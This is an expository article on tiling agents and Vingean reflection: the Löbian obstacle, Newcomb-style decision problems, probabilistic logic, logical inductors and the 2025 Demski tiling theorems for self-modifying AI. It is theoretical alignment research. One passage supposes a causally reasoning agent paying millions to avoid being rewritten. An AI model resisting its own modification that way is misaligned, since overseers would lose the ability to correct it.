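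### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that searches for proofs, avoids some of the simplifications in Fallenstein and Soares's model, such as large discrete time steps, but they conclude that it meets the same obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot use their argument to approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory. It could approve machines with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable. It also cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback, for the reason given earlier.

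The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that modifies its own code, tries each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but good results on those tasks do not establish how a version will behave on all other observations.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

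In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, presented some of MIRI's results in the LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* as evidence that important ideas often go undiscovered for a long time. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on program verification, objected in the comments that MIRI had misjudged the importance of Löb's theorem. He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without solving the problem, and that he saw no reason why AI systems should be different. He also pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, although no procedure can decide such questions for every program.

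Steinhardt explained that a program analyser can return "yes", "no" or "unsure" when checking whether a program meets its specification. If the answer for a proposed change is "unsure", an AI system can propose a different one. It can also choose changes that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every transition between groups that the new code might cause, and check the list. The list may include transitions that never happen, so the analyser may reject a safe change, but it will not accept an unsafe one.

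Benja Fallenstein replied that undecidability was not the difficulty. MIRI did not need a procedure that would work for every program, and it too started from the requirement that each change come with a proof. The trouble arises when a successor will itself accept changes on the basis of proofs. Steinhardt thought his scheme was safe because a change with a proof of safety is safe. Fallenstein wanted the AI system to be able to reason this way about its successor, but Löb's theorem prevents this. A first system cannot examine the design of its millionth descendant, which would use principles it does not understand, so it has to argue that each system builds only safe successors.

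In his second argument, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. He expected that with ordinary careful reasoning, the emulation would either make a disastrous change or be too unsure to make most of the changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way he knew to get enough confidence. Even small risks add up over that many changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a billion changes will include about a thousand harmful ones. For a 99 percent chance of no harmful changes, the risk per change must be no more than about one in 100 billion.

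This calculation assumes that one bad change can ruin the project. If the system can detect and reverse bad changes, it needs much less confidence in each change. In the same discussion, Steinhardt remarked that an agent thrown into disarray by a single wrong prediction would probably not last long anyway. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, answered that a wrong prediction about one situation affects one action, whereas a bad change to the decision procedure affects every later action. Errors also remain possible with proofs, since a valid proof may rest on a false description of the machine or its surroundings.

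Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated his work on a probabilistic way around Löb's theorem. But he thought the problem was real, since nobody had a formal account of how an agent could conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt expected some way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, to escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said this was essentially his view. He also wanted a concrete example of a system that would run into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI system that worked in the real world.

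Steinhardt's methods work well when the successor's behaviour can be reduced to a description that the parent can check. They don't show how to approve a successor whose future methods nobody can describe yet, which is the case Fallenstein had in mind. Amin has since built a self-modifying system that handles only the first case. An untrusted proposer, which could be a person or a language model, submits a change with a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it. The system is a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs), and a change may add new behaviour but must preserve what already worked. For example, the system accepts a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply the three numbers to give 24, but rejects one that would double every numerical result. Changes to the rules for accepting changes must pass a check one level up, but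 the proof checker stays fixed, so the system never has to prove that a new checker is sound. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection, in which systems reason about the soundness of systems like themselves, as an open question.

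## When others respond to the successor's design

A parent may fully trust its successor's proofs and still not want a successor that acts on them. The proofs compare actions using the do-operation, as does causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. If someone has already read the successor's code and responded to it, this comparison treats the response as fixed, even though the parent could have brought about a different one by choosing another design.

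### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

According to causal decision theory, the person should take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and taking both brings an extra 1,000 in either case. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional expectation E[U | A = a], as the spectator did in the chess example. On this theory, the person should take only the opaque box if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, since that has an expected value of 990,000 and taking both has one of 11,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and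 Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 percent favoured taking one.

The two theories disagree only if the person decides after the predictor has filled the boxes. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes but notes that any deliberation before the prediction might influence it. A parent still choosing its successor's design is deliberating before the prediction.

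### A predictor that reads the successor's code

Soares does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but his kind of graph can represent a version of it. The parent acts at A by installing a program at A′. A predictor P reads the program and fills the opaque box accordingly. The successor then chooses, without having seen inside the box. The design affects utility along two paths:

A → P → U and A → A′ → U.

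Suppose that the predictor is always right and that utility is the number of dollars received.

| Program installed | do(A′ := opaque box only) | do(A′ := both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Two-boxer | 0 | 1,000 |

A successor that reasons with do(A′ := a′) compares the two entries in its own row. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more in either row, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this, and the successor gets 1,000. But the parent chooses the row, and the program it installs determines the column, so it compares 1,000,000 at the top left with 1,000 at the bottom right and builds a one-boxer. The parent also reasons causally, because P lies downstream of A and do(A := a) changes the prediction.

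Here the parent can do better by 999,000 if it installs something other than a maximizer that shares its world model and utility function. The earlier averaging argument ruled this out, but that argument assumes that the value of an act at A′ does not depend on which program the parent installed there.

The predictor need not be very accurate. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, for example through education. He proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory if people's models are correct and the theory they follow affects utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption when the theory also influences the prediction. Causal decision theory gives the better average result only if imposing it instead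 of evidential decision theory raises the probability of a "both boxes" prediction by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is 0.001 here.

For a predictor that is right with probability q about either kind of program, Δ is 2q − 1, so the parent should build a one-boxer if q is above 50.05 percent. If the predictor ignored the code and looked only at who made the machine, Δ would be zero and the parent should build a two-boxer.

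### Soares's conditions in this example

Suppose the successor is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to take only the opaque box. It easily finds a proof that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, so it takes both. It meets condition (2), on how the successor picks its actions. If its theory is also weak enough for the parent to prove it sound, and installation is certain to succeed, then the theorem applies as long as condition (3), the comparison of the two fallbacks, holds.

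On the left side of (3), the parent installs this program and an intervention then makes it take only the opaque box. The predictor has read the program and left the box empty, so the left side is 0. The right side depends on the parent's own fallback:

- If the parent's fallback is to build a simple one-boxer, (3) requires 0 ≥ 1,000,000. It fails, so the theorem does not license the two-boxing successor.
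- If the parent's fallback is to do nothing, for a utility of 0, (3) requires 0 ≥ 0. It holds, so the parent may build the two-boxing successor.

In the second case the theorem's conclusion is true, since 1,000 is more than 0. But the parent has permission to build a successor like itself even though it would much prefer a different one. Which of the two it builds depends on its suggester, as with the tap in the field example.

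If the parent installed the successor's fallback alone, it would earn 1,000,000, because the predictor would read a program that takes one box. The left side of (3) is a different quantity. If the successor's suggester always returned an error, the successor would follow its fallback, and the predictor would fill the box. A good suggester usually raises a design's value, but here one that finds a valid proof reduces it from 1,000,000 to 1,000.

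Condition (3) also becomes harder to check. In the field example, the parent could compare the fallbacks without knowing whether the controller would find its proof. Now the left side of (3) is 0 if the successor will find the proof and 1,000,000 if it won't, so the parent may have to predict the choice that Vingean reflection was supposed to leave unpredicted. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 500 and it cannot tell whether the successor will find the proof. Building the successor would yield either 1,000 or 1,000,000, both better than 500, but the parent cannot prove (3) and would have to prove the target theorem another way.

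### A separate node for the policy

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two comparisons by adding nodes to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for its mechanism, the rule that determines how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy node has an arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction.

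Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the policy, so the prediction stays as it was and taking both boxes comes out ahead. Intervening on the policy changes the decision and the prediction together, so taking one box comes out ahead. Let Π′ be a policy node for the successor in the code-reading example, set by the parent's action. The parent compares values of

E[U | do(Π′ := π′)],

while the successor compares values of E_oa[U | do(A′ := a′)], in which the installed program is already fixed.

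Without a policy node, the graph cannot represent this difference. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that acts repeatedly in a graph with nodes for its actions but none for its policy. Intervening on its policy then means intervening on each of its future actions. They prove that this gives the same probabilities for the agent's next observation as intervening on its next action alone.

A policy node is not always enough, because the agent may also have seen the prediction. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take only one box on seeing it. An agent that sees the million and reasons from that observation takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, such an agent expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. An agent that had bound itself in advance to leave the 1,000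 whenever it saw the million would expect 990,010. MacDermott and colleagues explain that to get this result without a binding commitment, an agent must choose its whole policy and not condition on what it has seen. Updateless decision theory builds on this idea.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

A causal agent will sometimes pay to change its own future choices. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent can spend 300,000 on a contract that fines it 2,000 for taking both boxes. It will sign before the prediction but not after. If it signs before, it will take one box and end up with 700,000 instead of 1,000.

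*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example with no predictor. Someone is about to copy an agent and make the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can see that both copies will inherit whatever rule it adopts, so by causal decision theory it should become a cooperator and get 2. If it is copied first, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both therefore defect and get 1, and neither sees a reason to rewrite itself.

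The agent's utility function stays the same, but its standard for a good action changes once it has been copied. An agent that follows causal decision theory will therefore want to lock in its current standard. After doing so, it does well in problems that begin later, but it still does badly when someone's prediction is based on its earlier code.

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has stolen an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If its original code would lead it to rewrite itself, the researcher could work that out and would not release the virus. But the researcher's copy predates the rewrite, so no causal path leads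 from the rewrite to the prediction. An agent that reasons causally would conclude that the rewrite cannot prevent the attack and could raise its loss from 100 million to 150 million. Depending on how its causal graph represents the copy, the agent might even pay 49 million to avoid being rewritten.

The same thing happens in the code-reading version of Newcomb's problem if the predictor reads the parent's code and decides whether to fill the opaque box before the parent acts. P is then no longer downstream of A. Whatever the box contains, the parent gains 1,000 by building a two-boxer instead of a one-boxer, so it approves a successor that reasons as it does. The decision rule tiles again, but if the predictor foresees this, the successor finds the opaque box empty.

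### Is the theory at fault, or the problem?

Critics treat this instability as evidence against causal decision theory. Demski and colleagues call a theory that recommends switching to another one "in some sense inconsistent". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they find it absurd that people might have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones in case learning the correct theory made them worse off.

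Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. David Lewis responds to the one-boxers' taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, the parent's preference for a one-boxer does not count against taking both boxes, because a parent could have good reason to build an irrational successor if a predictor paid enough for one.

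Lewis hoped that one-boxers and two-boxers could at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. He tested this with a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice is irrational under evidential decision theory. But the announcement makes that choice evidence of getting the million, so evidential decision theory now recommends it, and the story is contradictory. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a predictor can reward irrationality, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

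In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell takes another defence from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which separates having a disposition from acting on it. In the example, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom, who always carries out his threats, can see this and leaves him alone. One day Tom mistakenly threatens Joe with a bomb, Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Chappell argues that taking the pill was a good idea even though ignoring that threat was a mistake. In the same way, a one-boxing disposition may be worth installing even if taking one box is a mistake at the time.

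Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone whose reasoning is too good. A commenter replied that the alternatives to causal decision theory are meant for worlds that respond to what an agent would do, not to how it decides. Later tiling theorems rely on a similar assumption, called fairness. The demon violates this assumption, but a predictor that fills the box for every program that takes one box satisfies it.

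The two sides disagree about whether the successor chooses rationally when it one-boxes, but the parent can act without settling this. If it can act before the prediction, a causal theorist would also tell it to build the one-boxer. A parent that follows causal decision theory therefore does not approve a successor that shares its rule, which means the rule does not tile here.

Neal offers a way for the causal rule itself to recommend taking one box. He argues that only a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate. If a simulated mind has the same experiences as a real one, the chooser cannot tell which it is, and its choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. A successor made of code is an obvious candidate for simulation. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that it is running inside the predictor or in front of the boxes, and it cares only about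 what the real successor receives. Taking one box then has a 50 percent chance of adding 1,000,000 and a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000. To reason this way, the successor needs a world model in which it may be acting at either of two places. In the graph above, it acts only at A′, and any simulation is left implicit in P.

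## The 2018 attempt to replace proofs with probabilities

Replacing proofs with probabilities might avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the parent would only have to expect the successor's estimates to be right on average. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to beliefs of this kind.

Let □_a φ now mean that the system assigns φ a probability of at least 1 − a. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would state that, for any a below 1, if the system proves □_a φ → φ, then it proves φ. Löb's proof uses the fact that a theory that proves a sentence can also prove that it does so. At this step, a system with only approximate access to its own probabilities can conclude only □_{a+b} φ from □_a φ, where b is positive but can be arbitrarily small.

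That small loss stops the proof. Suppose the self-referential sentence λ is equivalent to "if λ has a probability of at least 0.90, then φ". The argument proves only "if λ has a probability of at least 0.901, then φ", which covers fewer cases, so λ does not follow.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.99. It can therefore prove that if it gives "0 = 1" a probability of at least 0.99, then 0 = 1, because the "if" part is false. The probabilistic theorem would then make it prove 0 = 1, which it can refute. This problem doesn't arise for a consistent theory that relies on proofs, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in it.

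### A logic that nearly knows its own probabilities

All this required a system of probabilities that could describe itself without contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced such a system, developed by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and described it as a "loophole" in a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski showed that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that if it could, it could also express the liar's paradox, a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

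The new system replaces truth with a probability function ℙ, for which the language has a symbol P. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* discusses the conditions on ℙ. Provable sentences get probability 1, refutable ones get 0, and ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ). There is also a reflection principle:

If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Take a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5". If ℙ(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of this and would therefore assign G probability 1. If ℙ(G) were above 0.5, it would assign G probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so ℙ(G) = 0.5. The system is certain that P(G) is within any given positive margin of 0.5, but uncertain whether P(G) is below 0.5.

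Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a function exists, but they had no way to compute it. The announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody found a computable version and worked out in detail how a self-modifying agent would use it.

The system also failed a test that proof-based agents had failed, because an agent using it can put off pressing the button forever, in almost the same way. Fallenstein found this in *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, a technical report that MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for a related construction, an oracle that reports the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Let B_i be the statement that some agent presses the button at step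 i or later. The agent at step i waits if the oracle gives B_{i+1} probability 1, and otherwise presses. If the oracle gave B_i a probability below 1, it would also have to give B_{i+1} a probability below 1. The agent at step i would then press, making B_i certain, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give every B_i probability 1, and this is consistent with every agent waiting.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* adds another limit. Such a system can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, but it can't assign any positive probability to both being coherent and satisfying a reflection principle of its own. The shortened title omits this second condition. A parent would have trouble believing that a similar successor meets both conditions when it can't believe this of itself.

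### Logical inductors and a first result

Researchers at MIRI later found a computable alternative. A logical inductor gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it daily, as if the probabilities were prices in a market where simple programs trade. No efficient program can make unlimited profits in this market while risking a limited sum. If a late digit of π is too hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10 percent. In the limit, it also learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones.

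In June 2018, Diffractor posted a colleague's tiling result for agents that choose actions with such an inductor. In the limit, the agent expects its own choices to do at least as well as those of any efficient algorithm over a fixed number of steps, provided that the algorithm's actions don't depend on the environment or on the inductor's future prices. The result therefore covers only rivals that the agent can simulate in full, which leaves out most of what makes Vingean reflection hard.

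### A maximizer that picks its next version

In August, Diffractor tried again in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looking for conditions under which an expected-utility maximizer tiles in any environment. A policy here is a program that takes no input and outputs an action and the policy that will run at the next step. Every policy therefore starts a chain of successors. The utility function U assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each infinite sequence of actions. The notation below simplifies the post's.

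- E_n is the expectation that the agent uses at step n. It could come from a logical inductor.
- M_n is the maximizer at step n, and a_n is its action.
- Π_n is the set of policies that M_n considers as successors.
- U_n(x, π) is the utility if maximizers choose every action before step n, x is the action at step n, and π takes over at the next step. U_n(π) is the utility if π takes over at step n itself.

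M_n chooses the action x and successor π that maximize

E_n[U_n(x, π) | a_n = x].

It judges an action by conditioning on taking it, as evidential decision theory does. The aim is to show that M_{n−1} has no reason to prefer any rival policy ρ to M_n. Let a be the action M_n takes and M_n⁺ the successor it picks, and let r and ρ⁺ be the action and successor that ρ outputs.

The first assumption is that the agent values acting in general as highly as the particular action it will take:

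E_n[U_n(M_n)] = E_n[U_n(a, M_n⁺) | a_n = a].

This condition lets the parent reason about "whatever my successor does" without knowing what that is. Causal agents can violate it. Suppose an agent loses a game of heads or tails whenever a perfect predictor foresees its choice. A causal agent ends up choosing at random and values heads and tails at 0.5 each, because each would have won half the time. But it values "I take an action" at 0, because it always loses. An evidential agent values all three at 0. A commenter added that an ordinary reinforcement learner with an optimal Bayesian strategy also handles this game, if its prior contains no traps, because it comes to believe that its action causes the predictor's response.

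The second assumption is fairness. Learning that the maximizer takes an action must not change the expected utility of that action for someone else:

E_n[U_n(r, ρ⁺)] = E_n[U_n(r, ρ⁺) | a_n = r].

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor is unfair in this sense if it always predicts what the maximizer would do, even when a different agent is choosing. The maximizer would take only the opaque box, so this predictor puts 1,000,000 in it. The parent could then install a two-boxer and collect 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000.

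The third assumption, strategy-stealing, is that if ρ is in Π_{n−1}, then ρ⁺ is in Π_n, and M_n computes r before it chooses. In Diffractor's example, an environment rewards a "hamster dance". Suppose the maximizer is 80 percent sure that the next move is to raise the left arm, while another policy certainly knows the dance. Raising the left arm is worth 0.8 and handing over to the other policy is worth 1, so the maximizer hands over. If it could first compute the other policy's move, it could copy it, get 1 and remain a maximizer.

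The fourth assumption, conditional future-trust, takes over the work that the reflection schema does in Soares's theorem:

E_{n−1}[E_n[X] | φ] = E_{n−1}[X | φ].

Given φ, the parent's expectation of the successor's estimate of X need not equal the parent's own estimate of X. For example, let φ be "the coin landed heads" and let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the successor has not seen the coin, its estimate is 0.5, but the parent's estimate given φ is 1. The two can be equal if the successor is sure to know whether φ is true. In the proof, φ is "a_{n−1} = x", which describes the action just before the successor's own.

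### The proof

Suppose, for contradiction, that M_{n−1} expects more from taking x and handing over to ρ than from taking x and handing over to M_n. Before choosing, it reasons as follows about the case a_{n−1} = x.

1. By strategy-stealing, M_n could take r and install ρ⁺. It chose a and M_n⁺ instead, so E_n[U_n(a, M_n⁺) | a_n = a] ≥ E_n[U_n(r, ρ⁺) | a_n = r].
2. By the first assumption, the left side equals E_n[U_n(M_n)].
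3. By fairness, the condition on the right side can go. Since M_n has computed that ρ's action is r, what remains equals E_n[U_n(ρ)].
4. M_n knows that the previous action was x. The inequality therefore becomes E_n[U_{n−1}(x, M_n)] ≥ E_n[U_{n−1}(x, ρ)].
5. M_{n−1} has now proved that if a_{n−1} = x, this inequality holds. It takes its own expectation of both sides, given a_{n−1} = x.
6. By conditional future-trust, the inner expectations drop out: E_{n−1}[U_{n−1}(x, M_n) | a_{n−1} = x] ≥ E_{n−1}[U_{n−1}(x, ρ) | a_{n−1} = x].

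This contradicts the starting supposition. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the maximizer and the assumptions hold at every step, a maximizer at the first step will install maximizers forever.

The agent must still prove the conditional in step 5 and adjust its expectations to match, but it no longer needs a proof that its successor's theory is sound. It also does not need to know a or r, because only M_n has to compute r. M_n must be able to emulate every rival that its parent considered, and Diffractor acknowledged that this makes one policy clearly more powerful than the rest. The result does not help a maximizer judge a rival that is too complex for the next maximizer to run.

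### What a logical inductor can supply

Fairness depends on the environment, and strategy-stealing depends on how much the agent can compute. The other two assumptions concern the agent's beliefs. Diffractor thought a logical inductor probably satisfies the first of these in the limit. If the prices of "I take an action" and of the action actually taken differed predictably, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and profit once the action was known. On conditional future-trust, Diffractor called it "extremely plausible" that inductors attain the special case in the limit, but did not know whether they do. Even if they do, the proof uses exact equalities, and an inductor provides only approximations at any finite step.

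Exploration causes a further conflict. The conditional expectation E_n[U | a_n = x] has the probability of x in its denominator, so it is undefined if that probability is zero. If the probability is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the numerator changes the result by 0.5. An agent that never takes an action may also hold a bad opinion of it that nothing can correct. For example, it might believe that it would take the action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so never take it.

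The usual remedy is to take random actions occasionally. For an inductor's guarantees to apply, the probability of these explorations must not fall too quickly. A probability of 1/n at step n is enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. With 1/n², the agent would explore fewer than two times in total, on average.

But exploration breaks step 1 of the proof, which requires M_n to take the best action it can find. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the maximizer picks between them at random 1 percent of the time. The maximizer is then worth 0.995, while a rival that always takes the good action is worth 1, so the parent should hand control to the rival. The agent needs exploration to evaluate its options, but exploring gives it a reason to replace itself with something that doesn't explore. Diffractor described this as a "weird tension" and left it unresolved.

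### Objections from commenters

One commenter argued that fairness was redundant because U already depends only on the sequence of actions. Diffractor replied that the environment could contain a built-in prediction of the maximizer. U would still be a function of the actions fed into it, but learning that the maximizer takes x could lower the expected value of x. The commenter accepted this.

The same commenter pointed out that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true but undecidable sentence, so conditional future-trust cannot hold for every φ. Diffractor answered that the proof needs it only for statements the agent will have settled. The commenter replied that the agent must settle them by step n, not merely eventually, and Diffractor agreed. The commenter's proposed replacement, E_{n−1}[E_n[X | φ]] = E_{n−1}[X | φ], would not fix the proof, because M_{n−1} assumes φ before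 it reasons about the later expectation. Diffractor ended the exchange less confident in conditional future-trust.

The commenter also objected that a search through all programs would never finish. Diffractor had in mind a smaller set of programs that are sure to halt in reasonable time, with more added later. This makes the search possible, but the commenter pointed out that every policy in the set may be far from optimal.

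### How far the second attempt got

The June post ended with nine difficulties, which the August post revisited. Two of them, about simulating other algorithms and about simulating oneself, are similar enough to share a row.

| Difficulty in June | Position in August |
|---|---|
| An agent that plugs in other actions while predictions stay fixed takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Solved by conditioning on the agent's own action |
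| Conditioning on a long series of actions is unreliable, because any one series is very improbable | Avoided by looking one step ahead |
| The inductor may not find the statements that describe its own situation | Solved by defining past actions as the output of the chain of agents |
| A successor that has forgotten something may give judgements that the parent cannot use | Unsolved |
| The agent has to simulate the actions of a rival, or its own | Eased: only the next maximizer must know the rival's action |
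| An environment may punish one kind of agent | Excluded by fairness |
| The agent gets no feedback on rewrites it never makes | Partly solved, since only actions matter in a fair environment |
| Small doubts add up over many steps | Unsolved |

Diffractor illustrated the last row with a swimmer and a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would arrive, but still stay ashore for fear of giving up on the way. In the August proof, each maximizer looks only one step ahead, which Diffractor found promising. However, the proof uses exact equalities, which leave no errors to add up, so it does not test whether looking one step ahead helps.

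Diffractor was also unsure what the August agent would do in two familiar problems. The first was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once the rescue is over. The second was a version of the procrastination paradox in which the agent must eventually press a button but should wait as many turns as it can before doing so.

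## The 2025 tiling theorems for updateless expected-utility maximizers

In a paper dated 11 March 2025, Abram Demski and colleagues gave tiling theorems for expected-utility maximizers that have no fallback and never have to prove a successor's theory sound. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, his 2024 post inviting people to work on tiling with him, Demski had already explained why he gave up the Löbian approach. He had lost interest in it because results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough, "with much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought expected value was a better way to look at agents in general. He preferred to prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when those assumptions are not exactly true, rather than prove a safety condition for every action. He still expected Löb-like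 reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents.

The post rejects reflective oracles as a basis for a tiling theorem. A reflective oracle reports what any program will do, which gives agents what Demski calls a sort of "prophecy". An agent that can look up everything its successor will do can easily trust it, so a tiling theorem for such agents would not solve Vingean reflection.

From January 2025, Demski worked on the question with four students at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations* names all four, including his co-authors Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport.

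### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a collection of moments, each with a single decision to make. One moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. An agent tiles if its earlier moments (parents) trust its later ones (successors).

This standard is more demanding than Soares's, under which a parent may build any successor at least as good as the parent's fallback, even when something much better is available. The new definition requires that no available modification be better than leaving the successor alone. Some modifications may be equally good, though, and an agent that breaks ties carelessly might still carry one out.

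The definition also applies to two separate agents. A person trusts an AI system if the person has no cause to wish the system were different. An AI system trusts people if it is content to let them make their own decisions, including the decision to modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues also warn that a safety property rarely tiles by itself. Any argument that the property will last has to rely on other features of the agent, which must also last. The researchers therefore study a complete decision rule.

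One example is a game with two buttons, red and green. An experimenter asks an agent to press one, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

A policy-point pairs an observation with a response, such as "second time: green". A policy contains one policy-point for each observation. Some actions are self-modifying. For instance, on the first press, the agent might press green and also use a soldering iron to rewire itself to press green the second time. Every self-modifying action has a list of the policy-points it forces. It also has a look-alike, in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and no outside observer can tell the difference.

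A policy's effective policy is the result of replacing a self-modifying action with its look-alike, writing in the responses that the action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying actions are left. Suppose a policy is to press green and solder in a green response the first time, and to press red the second time. Its effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour, is to press green while pretending to solder, and then to press green again.

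Modifications of this kind can only commit the agent to particular responses. They cannot add a faster processor, replace the agent's method of reasoning, or depend on the current policy. The successor is the same agent facing another observation, so it may have information that the parent lacks, but it does not reason better.

### Updateless decision theory

The agents in these theorems follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent responds to an observation as it would have wanted to commit to responding before it knew what it would observe. It calculates expected utility from its prior, the probabilities it held before making any observation.

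The counterfactual mugging problem shows the difference this makes. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that updates on the coin landing heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. A UDT agent pays, because under its prior a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

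This matters for tiling because an agent that would refuse to pay has a reason to modify its later self. As LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an evidential agent would commit itself to paying if asked before the toss, and a causal agent would do the same if asked before Omega had copied it for the prediction. A UDT agent pays without any commitment, so it has no such reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem that made this informal argument rigorous.

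An agent that does not update can still learn from evidence, because its policy can assign different responses to different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls one by one, the agent states the probability that the next is red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts. If the first ball is red, the response with the best average score over all possible draw orders is 4/9, which is also the answer an updating agent would give.

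Whether a UDT agent acts as if it had updated depends on which of its possible actions others respond to. Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging by giving the coin an unknown bias and letting the agent watch some practice tosses. In the first variant, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after these same practice tosses. The agent should then estimate the bias from them and pay if its probability of heads is below 10/11. In the second, Omega averages what the agent would have done on heads over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it saw.

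Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. On seeing o, it picks the action a that maximizes

E[u | π(o) = a],

where u is utility, the expectation comes from the prior, and "π(o) = a" is the agent's own statement "I respond to o with a". UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses a complete policy instead. It finds the π that maximizes expected utility, given "my policy is π", and then looks up its response to o.

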